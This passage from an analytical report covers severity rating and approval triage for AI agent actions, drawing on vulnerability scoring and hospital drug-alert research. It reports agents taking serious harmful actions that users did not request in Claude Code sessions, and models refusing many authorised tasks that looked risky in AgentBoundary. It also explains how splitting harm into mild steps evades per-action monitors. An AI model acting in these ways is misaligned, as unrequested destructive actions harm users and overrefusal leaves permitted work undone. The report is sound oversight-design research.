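| Permanently delete one record with a high-risk tool | 2 | +1 no undo, −1 single item | 1, medium |

The adjustment correctly separates one ticket from fifty, but it stops growing after the eleventh ticket and disappears if the agent creates the tickets one at a time. In the last row, two mild features outweigh the lack of an undo path, so a permanent deletion runs without approval unless the tool has a separate flag that always requires approval. Deleting a stray note this way may be fine, but deleting the only copy of a contract is not.

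These faults come from adding up whole levels, and a designer can fix them while keeping the basic idea. The rating could rise one level for each tenfold increase in quantity, counted over the session instead of the call. An irreversible action could have a minimum level, however small its reach.

### Leaving out authorisation and confidence

Authorisation affects $p$, not $L$. A single score for both can hide how much damage an action could do, as Pan and Hou's cross-brand flag for headquarters staff shows. Suppose an agent uses a medium-risk tool to edit three of another brand's inventory records. The cross-brand adjustment normally raises the call to high, so a person must approve it. If the user's role has the flag, the call stays at medium and runs without approval. That may be the right decision, but the log now shows a lower severity for the same possible damage. Anyone who later sorts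 the log by severity to find actions worth checking will reach this one too late.

An agent that judges permission by how risky an action looks also leaves useful work undone. *AgentBoundary* varied how risky a task looked independently of whether it was authorised. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed did worse on the first measure and better on the second, at 66.4% and 90.2%. Most systems in the test behaved as if they had a single setting for caution, gaining on one measure while losing on the other.

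A rubric can also mix severity with likelihood. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) grades an agent's tool calls from 0 to 3, where 3 is safest, and gives a 1 both to a likely mild harm and to a possible severe one. It applies these grades to risky calls that the agent made without asking permission. This is reasonable for marking an agent's behaviour, but in triage a 1 has the same drawback as a bare expected loss, because it doesn't show whether the harm is mild but likely or severe but less likely.

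The severity rating should exclude existing oversight for a similar reason. If an approval prompt lowers an action's rating, a designer may remove the prompt because the rating is low. Shang and colleagues count oversight among their six sources of risk, and when they removed the check before an action took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. Some of that change may come from the scoring, since an agent can do the same thing in both versions and cause harm only in the one without the check.

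The rater's confidence needs its own field too. Suppose a mistaken push would cost \$100 if a repository is private and \$100,000 if it is public, and the rater can't tell which it is. If each level on the scale stands for ten times the loss of the level below, the midpoint between the two stands for about \$3,200. But if the two cases are equally likely, the expected loss is about \$50,000. A rater who records the midpoint understates the loss and hides the doubt. Recording both ends of the range shows which fact to look up, and the repository's visibility is usually easy to check.

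Separating these ratings takes care even in a controlled test. Of the 24 pairs of scenarios that Pochampally intended to vary only in stakes or reversibility, 13 also differed in some other way, such as whether the task could succeed. When only the other 11 pairs were counted, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol's willingness to act fell from 41.7 to 12.0 percentage points, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 100 points.

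### Rating severity and explicit requests in Claude Code sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing data for training and analysis. A model re-graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first rated harm severity, where 0 meant a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, 7 meant production-level harm and 10 meant company-wide, irreversible harm. The second rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Without the second scale, an agent deleting production data at the user's request would have counted the same as an agent deleting it unasked.

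Harmful actions of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. A cut-off at 7 is a good choice because 7 is an anchor on the scale. A cut-off at 5 would depend more on how the grading model assigned scores between 0 and 7.

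These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use and may not show which mode has the lower rate. Suppose the pipeline flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, the flagged ones would include 63 manual sessions with serious unrequested harm and 72 auto mode sessions. With equal numbers of sessions, auto mode would have more of these harmful sessions whenever the pipeline flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The percentages also leave out harm in sessions the pipeline never flagged.

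Users at the time could also choose whether to use auto mode, and Anthropic had advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions included more work that could do production-level harm, which would overstate auto mode's advantage. But auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches, so its sessions may contain more actions, and counting by session would then understate its advantage per action.

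Anthropic gives no session counts or margins of error for this comparison, and no check of the grading model against human graders. The study supports the claim that serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval among flagged sessions from these accounts, but it can't show that the approval method caused the difference.

### How far raters agree

A severity scale is useful only if different raters give similar answers. Several recent studies have labelled agent actions or tools and measured agreement, usually with κ or α, which are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For *LatentRiskBench* (2026), Cong, He and colleagues asked people whether an office agent's actions broke stated policies. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts marked the harmful steps in longer workflows.

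| Study | What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | Whether an action broke a policy | 0.90 between two people |
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | Which steps were harmful | 0.82 among experts |
| Pochampally | Whether the agent should act | 0.54 among three people |
| Li and colleagues | Risk level of a tool, 1 to 5 | 0.52 and 0.86 among three models, on two sets of tools; 0.36 between one person and the final labels |

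The tasks and statistics differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but people agreed well on yes-or-no questions about harm or stated rules and much less when rating severity on a five-level scale from a tool's name and description. Turan found roughly the same lower level of agreement among simulated reviewers labelling 125 actions.

Plain percentages can make agreement look better than it is. The person who checked 150 of Li and colleagues' labels matched them exactly 60% of the time and came within one level 77.3% of the time. But 94% of all the tools were at level 1 or 2, so answering "1" every time would match about 62% of the labels, and answering "2" every time would come within one level of about 98%. *AgentBoundary* reports that human and automatic scores for tool risk were within one point in 96.7% of comparisons, which is also weak evidence on a scale of only 0 to 3.

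The larger disagreements in Li and colleagues' check were mostly about vague descriptions of access to personal, financial or health data, which the human rater judged more severe. Showing raters the actual call and the records it would read or change should remove some of that disagreement. An organisation testing its own scale should include many severe actions in the sample, because a random sample will contain very few.

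### Common faults in severity ratings

A severity scale can put too many actions at its top level. The HIGH level in Zheng and colleagues' scale covers posting a review, sending an email and deleting an account. For an agent that answers customers' emails, almost every action that matters would be HIGH, so the rating could not help anyone choose between them. Pan and Hou's score has a milder form of this problem, since it cannot go above critical however many adjustments apply.

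Most agent actions belong near the bottom of a severity scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk, and separately for autonomy. The vast majority were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If a new scale puts a third of an ordinary day's actions in its top level, its anchors are probably too mild.

**Models can mistake the worst case for the typical one.** In Zheng and colleagues' tests, models often rated the middle steps of a serious task as HIGH, such as filling in a field on a passport application, although nothing happens until the agent presses Submit. They also missed many actions that were HIGH. GPT-4o, on average the most accurate of the models not trained on the labels, rated only 57.5% of actions correctly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and training on the labels helped a great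 deal. A small model trained this way caught 90% of HIGH actions on new websites of the kinds its training had covered, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which it had not.

People can make the same mistake if they are asked "What could go wrong?", because almost any email could in theory start a lawsuit. Suppose 99% of wrongly sent emails cost \$20 to put right, the typical loss, and 1% cost \$50,000, the worst loss. The $L$ in the formula should be the average, about \$520. A designer who asks for the typical loss, a credible worst loss and a rough chance of the worst can estimate that average.

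**Harm can be spread over several mild steps.** Cong and colleagues built pairs of workflows that end in the same action, which an earlier step makes harmless in one and a violation in the other. In one case, an agent sends a promotional campaign to an outside marketing platform, which is routine unless an earlier step added internal pricing to the draft. A model that saw only the last action caught 9% of 100 such violations. When it first worked out the state of the workflow, including what the draft contained and where it was going, it caught 96% and still allowed 94% of the harmless versions.

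Even a rule-based check that could read the earlier steps, but did not work out their combined effect, left 92% of the violations in place. The researchers kept only cases in which no single action revealed the violation, so the 9% is partly a result of the design, and the test does not show how common such cases are. Some of the violations came from a missing approval, which is a question of authorisation rather than severity, but accumulated content and a changed destination both affect severity directly.

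A harness can keep a running record of what sensitive data the agent has read, where it has sent data, and how much it has spent or changed. The rater then judges each new action against that record. In a trial on a company's marketing agent, Cong and colleagues' check typically added 0.43 seconds and cost about \$0.0028 per action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends adding hard limits, such as spending caps, for actions that are safe one at a time but dangerous together. If an attacker splits a \$100,000 transfer into a hundred transfers of \$1,000, a cap of \$5,000 a day lets only five through each day, even if each one looks mild.

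## Turning severity into a decision in security operations

Security teams had more warnings than they could read long before AI agents began asking for approval. A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack, and a vulnerability management team decides which known software flaws to fix first. Both once sorted their work mainly by severity but now also use separate evidence about whether anyone needs to act.

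### How an alert reaches an analyst

Laptops, servers, mail systems and login services send records of their activity to a central store. Detection rules search the records for suspicious patterns, such as fifty failed logins followed by a successful one, and create an alert for each match. Whoever writes a rule usually gives it a severity in advance. A first-line analyst takes alerts from the queue, often the most severe first, and looks up who owns the account, what the machine is for and whether the same thing has happened before. The analyst then closes the alert or passes it on for a full investigation.

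An alert's severity describes how bad the event would be if it were an attack, not whether it is one. An administrator testing the strength of staff passwords can trigger the same alert as an intruder guessing them, and the analyst's job is largely to tell the two apart.

### Separate systems for harm and likelihood

Vulnerability management has gone further in separating the two questions and has public systems for each. It deals with flaws that have a CVE number, an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue.

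The **Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)** rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those from 9.0 are Critical. The rater answers eight questions. Four concern how an attacker would reach and use the flaw, three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one asks whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, give the formula for version 3.1, the most widely accepted one. If the damage cannot spread, the score, rounded up to one decimal place, is

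$$\text{Base} = \min(\text{Impact} + \text{Exploitability},\ 10)$$

The formula adds the two parts, so an easy attack can make up for limited harm. For example, a flaw scores 7.3 if it gives total control of a machine, but only to someone who already has a login there and can get another user to click on something. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet do limited damage gets the same score.

Ease of attack also differs from likelihood, since attackers leave most flaws that are easy to exploit alone. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, tells users that CVSS scores measure severity, not risk. Yet *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) found that 59% of the 196 CVSS users surveyed used CVSS to help set priorities.

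The **Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)** estimates likelihood. A machine-learning model trained on past attacks gives each flaw a probability, updated daily, that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. It ignores both the damage and the defences of any particular organisation. To get a yearly figure, Hellsten and colleagues assumed that the monthly probability stays constant:

$$P_{365} = 1 - (1 - P_{30})^{365/30}$$

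A 1% chance in a month becomes about 11.5% in a year if the monthly chance stays the same. That assumption is rough because the scores change often, but the calculation shows that a probability is hard to interpret without its time period.

The **Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)** list contains flaws that attackers have already exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created it in 2021 and directed federal agencies to fix the listed flaws within set periods (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*).

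Hellsten and colleagues describe a study by Tan and colleagues of about 132,000 CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records, which found no clear correlation between the two. In the formula for the value of a review, this means that $p$ varies without following $L$, so a severity cut-off works badly. CVSS alone might be enough if severe flaws were also the most likely targets.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four rating systems on 600 Microsoft flaws. Hellsten and colleagues report that only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. Some disagreement is acceptable when systems measure different things, since a likelihood score that always matched the severity score would be redundant.

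Koscinski and colleagues also found that fewer than 20% of the flaws that later joined the KEV list had ever scored above 0.5 on EPSS beforehand. This is a harsh test of a probability, because only about one flaw in a hundred is exploited, so a score of 0.1 already marks a flaw as unusually likely to be exploited. A fairer test would check whether attackers exploit about a tenth of the flaws that score 0.1. However, more than 22% of the exploited flaws had no EPSS score at all before the attack, so no cut-off would have caught them.

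### A decision tree instead of a score

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019. The user answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action instead of a number. *What is SSVC?*, from CERT/CC, the institute's vulnerability coordination centre, requires every question and outcome to be explainable to a non-expert.

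In CISA (2022), the agency announced its own version, with questions about the state of exploitation, the control an attacker would gain, whether attackers can automate the attack, the importance of the system to the organisation's mission, and the effect on public well-being. It has four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Track | Takes no action now and fixes the flaw on the usual schedule |
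| Track* | Keeps the usual schedule but watches the flaw more closely |
| Attend | Involves supervisors and fixes the flaw sooner than usual |
| Act | Involves senior leaders and fixes the flaw as soon as possible |

In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that uses a shorter SSVC table to set deadlines for federal agencies. The table is based on four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they would gain total rather than partial control.

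In a hypothetical example, a flaw in a payroll server on an internal network gives total control to anyone with an ordinary login, but nobody is known to have exploited it. A second flaw, in a public website, lets anyone read a limited amount of stored data, and attackers are already using automated tools to do so.

| | Payroll server | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 8.8, High | 5.3, Medium |
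| On the KEV list | No | Yes |
| Publicly exposed | No | Yes |
| Attack can be automated | No | Yes |
| Control gained | Total | Partial |
| Outcome on the 2022 tree, medium mission and well-being impact | Track | Attend |
| Deadline under the 2026 table | Next system upgrade | 3 days |

CVSS ranks the payroll server first, and both versions of SSVC rank the website first. If both systems were essential to the organisation's mission, the outcomes in CISA's 2022 guide would rise to Track* for the payroll server and Act for the website, but the order would stay the same. The 2022 tree does not include exposure, so its outcomes differ because of exploitation and automation. In the 2026 table, exposing the payroll server to the internet would shorten its deadline to 14 days.

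The full table, in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, shows how the effect of severity depends on the other three answers. If all three are no, a flaw can wait until the next upgrade whether it gives total or partial control. Going from partial to total control shortens the deadline in four of the eight possible combinations of those answers. In one more, the deadline stays at three days, but total control adds a search for signs that attackers have already got in. In the remaining three, total control makes no difference.

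The deadlines depend on which criteria a flaw meets as well as how many. A flaw that is only on the KEV list gets 14 days, while one that is only exposed gets 60. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* describes the deadlines as depending on the number of criteria met, but a designer who replaced the table with a count of yes answers would lose that difference.

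The directive measures harm crudely, by how much control an attacker gains over the software. It doesn't account for what the software is for, so a hospital's drug-dispensing system and a canteen menu can get the same deadline. The 2022 tree handles this better, but it requires information that no outside database can supply.

### Ranking 100,000 flaws

The number of new flaws has made it harder to rely on severity alone. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, concludes, as is common, that teams need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact as well as severity scores.

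VulnCheck puts the share of exploited flaws at about 1.4%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that this is the number of flaws newly added to VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Many of the newly listed flaws date from earlier years, so 1.4% is not the chance that a flaw published this year will be exploited. For comparison, VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year.

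The number of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the total number of flaws. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of known exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November, a rise of about 54%, while the number of CVEs roughly doubled. If the share of flaws rated High or Critical stays the same, a team that works through all of those has about twice as much to do, compared with about 50% more for a team that starts with known exploited flaws.

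But the second team has less time for each flaw. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. For 23% of the newly exploited flaws, evidence of attack dated from the day of publication or earlier.

CISA's new deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026. CISA tested them on the flaws at one large agency, and CyberScoop reports that 1% fell in the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The result is encouraging but comes from a single agency, and a former head of the KEV list doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the KEV list in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

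A decision tree also needs answers to its questions, and these are often missing. Garrity says in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA has published SSVC answers for only 45.8% of CVEs. VulnCheck sells the missing answers, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but an agency without them must find out for itself how an attack works.

The KEV list can also lag behind attackers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy installations of OpenEMR, a medical records system, that VulnCheck set up to attract attacks. Attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Nearly a month later, none of OpenEMR's flaws was on the KEV list. If an exposed flaw gives attackers only partial control but they can automate its exploitation, its absence from the list means a deadline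 of 14 days instead of three.

Severity is still useful when the number of reports rises. Cornelißen reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now takes reports of Low and Medium flaws in public and keeps its private channel for High and Critical ones. More than 90% of recent reports were below High. curl uses severity to decide who may see a report before there is a fix, a decision that depends mainly on how much harm early disclosure could do.

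### How consistently people score flaws

CVSS has detailed written rules and worked examples, yet trained people often apply them differently. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 participants to score four flaws each. For each of the five flaws the researchers analysed, about 60% said the damage could not spread beyond the flawed component and about 40% said it could. Agreement was below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

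Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one flaw a different severity level. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The researchers had deliberately chosen flaws that experts found contentious, so ordinary scoring is probably more stable. But the flaws were also of common types, so a team would regularly run into such disagreements.

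People who had used CVSS for longer did not score more accurately. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but over 30% of all participants had never read them. A designer could put the rule and an example next to each question in the rating form, where raters are more likely to see them.

Wunder and colleagues describe earlier studies that also found differences. In a study by Holm and Afridi with 384 participants, 38% of the ratings differed in severity level from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. Allodi and colleagues had 73 people score 30 flaws. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but even those two groups' scores varied widely.

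A participant in Wunder and colleagues' study admitted falsely answering that an attacker would need physical access, because the honest answers gave too high a score. This is predictable when a severity score determines what happens next, because a rater who disagrees with the decision can only change it by misreporting the harm. With a separate field for review need, the rater could record that the harm would be serious but that no one needs to review the case.

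None of these studies tested SSVC. Analysts have little room to disagree about whether a flaw is on a published list, but they could disagree about the line between partial and total control as much as about anything in CVSS.

### Risk-based alerting

Several detections on the same account may easily justify an analyst's time, even though a single one is often too weak to. Risk-based alerting therefore adds each detection to a record for the account or machine involved, instead of alerting an analyst every time. Each entry gets points based on how suspicious the event is. When the total over a set period, such as 24 hours, passes a limit, the system sends the analyst one alert with all the entries.

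Suppose the limit is 100, and one employee's account triggers these detections in an afternoon:

| Event | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Login from a new country | 20 | 20 |
| New rule forwarding mail to an outside address | 35 | 55 |
| Download of 400 files | 30 | 85 |
| First connection to the payroll server | 25 | 110: alert |

A per-event cut-off of 50 would have missed all four events, while a cut-off of 20 would have sent the analyst four separate alerts, plus one for every employee who logs in while on holiday.

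Adding points has a justification in probability theory. If the detections are independent, each multiplies the odds of an attack by a likelihood ratio, $r_i$, which is how many times more common the event is on compromised accounts than on ordinary ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log(\text{odds after}) = \log(\text{odds before}) + \sum_i \log r_i$$

Suppose one account in 10,000 is compromised on a given day, and three detections have likelihood ratios of 20, 30 and 10. The strongest detection alone raises the chance that an account is compromised to about 0.3%. All three together multiply the odds by 6,000 and raise that chance to about 38%.

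On this reasoning, the points should measure only evidence of an attack, so the payroll connection should get no extra points because payroll data is sensitive. A system can instead set a lower limit for accounts that could do more damage.

Adding scores overstates the risk when detections share a cause. An employee who travels with a new laptop may trigger "new country", "new device" and "unusual hours" in a single login, and the system should not count these as three independent pieces of evidence. A noisy rule that adds ten points each time it fires can also reach the limit by itself, so repeats should add little or nothing. Conversely, the total can stay too low if a patient attacker spreads the steps over several weeks. Some events, such as a program encrypting every file on a server, should go to an analyst immediately whatever the total.

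Raising the alert threshold on any system would reduce the number of alerts, so the reductions vendors often advertise for risk-based alerting don't show that it catches attacks better. A better test would replay past attacks and compare how many of them each design brings to an analyst for the same number of alerts.

### What is known about analyst fatigue

Security staff report being overloaded. Koscinski and colleagues cite a survey of over 600 professionals in which 63% said they could not act on the large number of alerts and 67% felt they lacked time to deal with every flaw. These opinions about workload don't show how it affects decisions.

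Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and then interviewed 21. Participants said that false alarms were very common, but they attributed most of them to what the study calls benign triggers, where the rule correctly detected an event that had a legitimate explanation. The password test in the earlier example is a benign trigger. The samples are small, and the 99% in the title is not a measured rate, but it is useful to separate benign triggers from incorrect detections because they have different remedies. A rule that detects events incorrectly needs rewriting, whereas handling a benign trigger requires information about what the organisation permits.

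*Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the problem's causes and remedies, so its conclusions can only be as strong as the studies it covers. Designers of approval prompts would most like to know how much an analyst's catch rate falls as the queue grows, but the interviews could not measure that. Hospital studies come closer, because hospital software often logs each warning and the clinician's response.

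AI assistance may reduce the work per alert. In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh, Tariq and colleagues examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months of ordinary work. The analysts mostly used it to interpret technical data, such as unfamiliar commands, and to improve their writing. They still made the decisions themselves. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the model helped them catch more attacks.

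### What carries over to agent approvals

Benign triggers resemble the false alarms that approval prompts produce, such as a prompt to confirm dropping a table the user told the agent to drop. Giving the system the user's instruction prevents that false alarm and still lets it stop a deletion the user didn't request. Intent is easier to check with agents, because an approval prompt can go straight to the person who gave the instruction, while a security analyst must often work out what an account's owner intended.

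The decision table also works for triaging agent actions. A designer can make severity matter only if the user did not name the action, or make a particular combination of answers always lead to refusal. Such rules are awkward to express as a sum of points. The table has to stay small, since each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of rows. Four questions give 16 rows, which a person can check, but eight would give 256. The designer must also decide what happens when an answer is unknown. If an agent cannot tell whether a repository is public, the table should not default to the row for private ones.

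Shared evidence about likelihood carries over less well to agent actions. The same software flaw exists in thousands of organisations, so an attack on one is useful evidence for the others, but whether an agent's action is wrong depends on what a particular user asked for. An organisation can keep a list of its own agents' past mistakes, but a shared list like KEV would mainly help with things that recur across organisations, such as a malicious package or a known trick for hijacking agents.

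Waiting also affects alerts and approvals differently. Most alerts describe events that have already happened, so an alert in the queue gives a possible attacker more time but does not usually stop anyone else's work. An approval prompt holds up the action itself. If an agent needs ten approvals in sequence and each waits 30 minutes for a two-minute check, the reviewer spends 20 minutes and the task is delayed by more than five hours. A limit on reviewers' time that is acceptable for alerts can therefore cause long delays for approvals. Wrongly refusing a good action also loses its benefit, whereas fixing a flaw that a team ranked too high is still useful.

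Running totals also have a timing problem, because risk-based alerting assesses the early events only after they happen. Suppose an agent reads the payroll file, creates a public link to it and then tries to email the link to an outside address, and each step adds 40 points towards a limit of 100. If the harness adds the points before running each step, it stops the email, but the public link already exists. A running total therefore suits steps that someone can undo. The harness should check any step that exposes or destroys data before running it, however low the total is.

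## Choosing which warnings interrupt in hospitals

Hospital software has interrupted doctors and nurses with warnings for decades, and researchers can check whether a dismissed warning mattered by comparing the software's logs with patients' records.

Most of the evidence concerns prescribing software and bedside monitors. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies and the usual doses. If two of the drugs are dangerous together, it shows a pop-up. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or **override** the alert, which means letting the order go ahead unchanged. This works much like an approval prompt, because the order doesn't go through until the doctor responds. A bedside monitor tracks signs such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. That alarm is closer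 to a security alert, because the event is already under way.

### Harm, interruption and force

Designing a warning involves three choices, which are easy to confuse because one severity grade can settle all of them at once.

| Choice | Options in prescribing software | Equivalent for an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the harm could be | A severity grade | A severity rating |
| Whether to interrupt | A pop-up, or a passive note the doctor can ignore | An approval prompt, or a notification |
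| How hard it is to go ahead | One click, a required reason, or a hard stop that forbids the order | A plain yes, a yes with an explanation, or a hard denial |

The Dutch national drug database treats the first two choices separately. It grades the seriousness of an interaction between two drugs from A to F and also records whether the interaction requires action (van der Sijs, 2009, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). Only the interactions that require action, 64% of those listed, normally trigger an alert.

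Even that was too many for doctors at the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, where van der Sijs led the introduction of the prescribing software. She showed 18 doctors and six pharmacists 24 interaction alerts that doctors there often overrode, and asked which ones the hospital could safely switch off. The seriousness grade did not predict their answers. Eleven of the 24 people would have switched off a warning with the top grade, F, about taking potassium with a diuretic that makes the body retain it. Only five would have switched off a grade B warning about combining certain prostate and blood-pressure drugs.

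All six pharmacists and four of the six internists would have dropped the potassium warning, but none of the six surgeons would. Internists routinely measured their patients' potassium, so they expected to notice a problem anyway, whereas surgeons admitted that they did not routinely measure it. The possible harm was the same on both kinds of ward, but the interruption was more useful to the surgeons.

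No alert won unanimous agreement for removal, and the most popular candidate got 13 of 24 votes. Van der Sijs suggested studying alerts tailored to each specialty, but cautioned that knowing about a danger does not prevent slips in carrying out a good plan. In a British study she cites, such slips accounted for 57% of prescribing errors, and they often happened because the doctor was busy or distracted. The same caution applies to experienced users of agents.

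### What an override rate measures

Doctors override most alerts. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers. Nine gave override rates, most of them between 49% and 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, in 23 studies. More recently, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals, of which staff overrode 95%. Inpatient orders there produced more than three alerts for every drug prescribed.

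An override rate is a poor measure of how many dangerous orders get through. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 alerts point to an order that the doctor should change. One doctor reads them all, changes those 80 orders and overrides the other 920 alerts. Another changes 80 orders picked at random and also overrides 920 alerts. Both have an override rate of 92%, but the first catches every order that should be changed and the second catches about 8% of them.

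To tell these cases apart, researchers ask experts to read the records and judge whether each override was appropriate. Poly and colleagues found that the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies, and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions alone. For kidney-related alerts, the review gives a minimum of 27%, but its table includes a figure of 12%.

Some of this spread comes from the reviewers' criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care from 2009 to 2011 and judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. Nanji and colleagues studied outpatients over the same three years and judged 12% of interaction alert overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, with scores of 0.79 to 0.97 where 1 is perfect, but they were applying the same written rules. The first study also sampled only the 62 clinicians with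 the highest override rates, so its figure may not hold for other clinicians.

Many alerts are accurate but come too late to be useful. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant to the patient's situation or concerned a problem the clinic was already handling. If all the alerts in the study had interrupted doctors, the doctors would have been right to override 91% of them.

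Even so, in three studies in the 2006 review, between 2.3% and 6% of overrides preceded an injury from a drug. Two of these studies also judged whether the injuries were preventable. One found no preventable injuries, while the other found them in 0.8% of overrides, or eight in every 1,000. If reading an alert takes 30 seconds, reading 1,000 takes a little over eight hours, so a doctor who recognised all eight dangerous orders would spend about an hour per injury prevented. That could be a good use of a doctor's time, even with an override rate above 90%, but it is difficult to stay attentive enough to recognise the eight.

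The evidence on how attention declines as alerts increase is thinner than the term "alert fatigue" suggests. At one Boston hospital, overrides of allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. Across the studies in the 2006 review, however, hospitals with more alerts per order did not have clearly higher override rates, perhaps because there were so few studies. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a survey in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported losing more vigilance than those who received fewer than ten, but they were rating their own vigilance, and their wards may have differed in other ways. Designers cannot use these findings to predict the catch rate at a given number of alerts.

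### What severity tiers achieved

The best-known evidence for sorting alerts by severity comes from *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which compared a year of alerts at two US academic hospitals. Both used the same service to detect drug interactions. One displayed alerts according to severity and put a hard stop on the most severe, while the other did not distinguish alerts by severity.

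| | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Clinicians complied, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Clinicians complied, most severe alerts | 100% | 34% |
| Clinicians complied, moderately severe alerts | 29% | 10% |

The 100% compliance rate is the least informative number in the table. A hard stop left clinicians no way to refuse, so the rate doesn't show that they found the warnings more convincing. The result for moderately severe alerts is better evidence, because clinicians at the hospital with tiers complied almost three times as often.

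*Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide summarising these results, suggests they occurred because the hospital with tiers had fewer interruptive alerts and so probably less alert fatigue. If so, the benefit came from interrupting less, and severity was just a way to choose which alerts to make passive. But there were only two hospitals, and they may have differed in training, patients or habits. Clinicians can also comply with a bad alert, so higher compliance doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

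Van der Sijs and her team tested the severity label on its own, adding a description of the seriousness to each interaction alert and leaving the alerts as interruptive as before. Overrides rose from 10.8 to 12.8 per 100 orders. They rose most for medium-level alerts, by 24.8%, but also rose by 6.2% for high-level alerts. Most of the doctors who answered a survey found the label helpful. Some doctors may have overridden an alert and then monitored the patient more closely, and a rise in alerts per order would also have raised the override rate. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that putting a coloured severity badge on every approval prompt will make people read the prompts more carefully.

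Earlier studies also found that severity had a modest and uneven effect. These are the shares of alerts that doctors overrode in two studies covered by the 2006 review, by Nightingale and colleagues and by Weingart and colleagues:

| Study and type of alert | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale, overdose | 27% | – | 53% |
| Nightingale, drug interaction | 85% | – | 93% |
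| Weingart, drug interaction | 89% | 96% | 85% |

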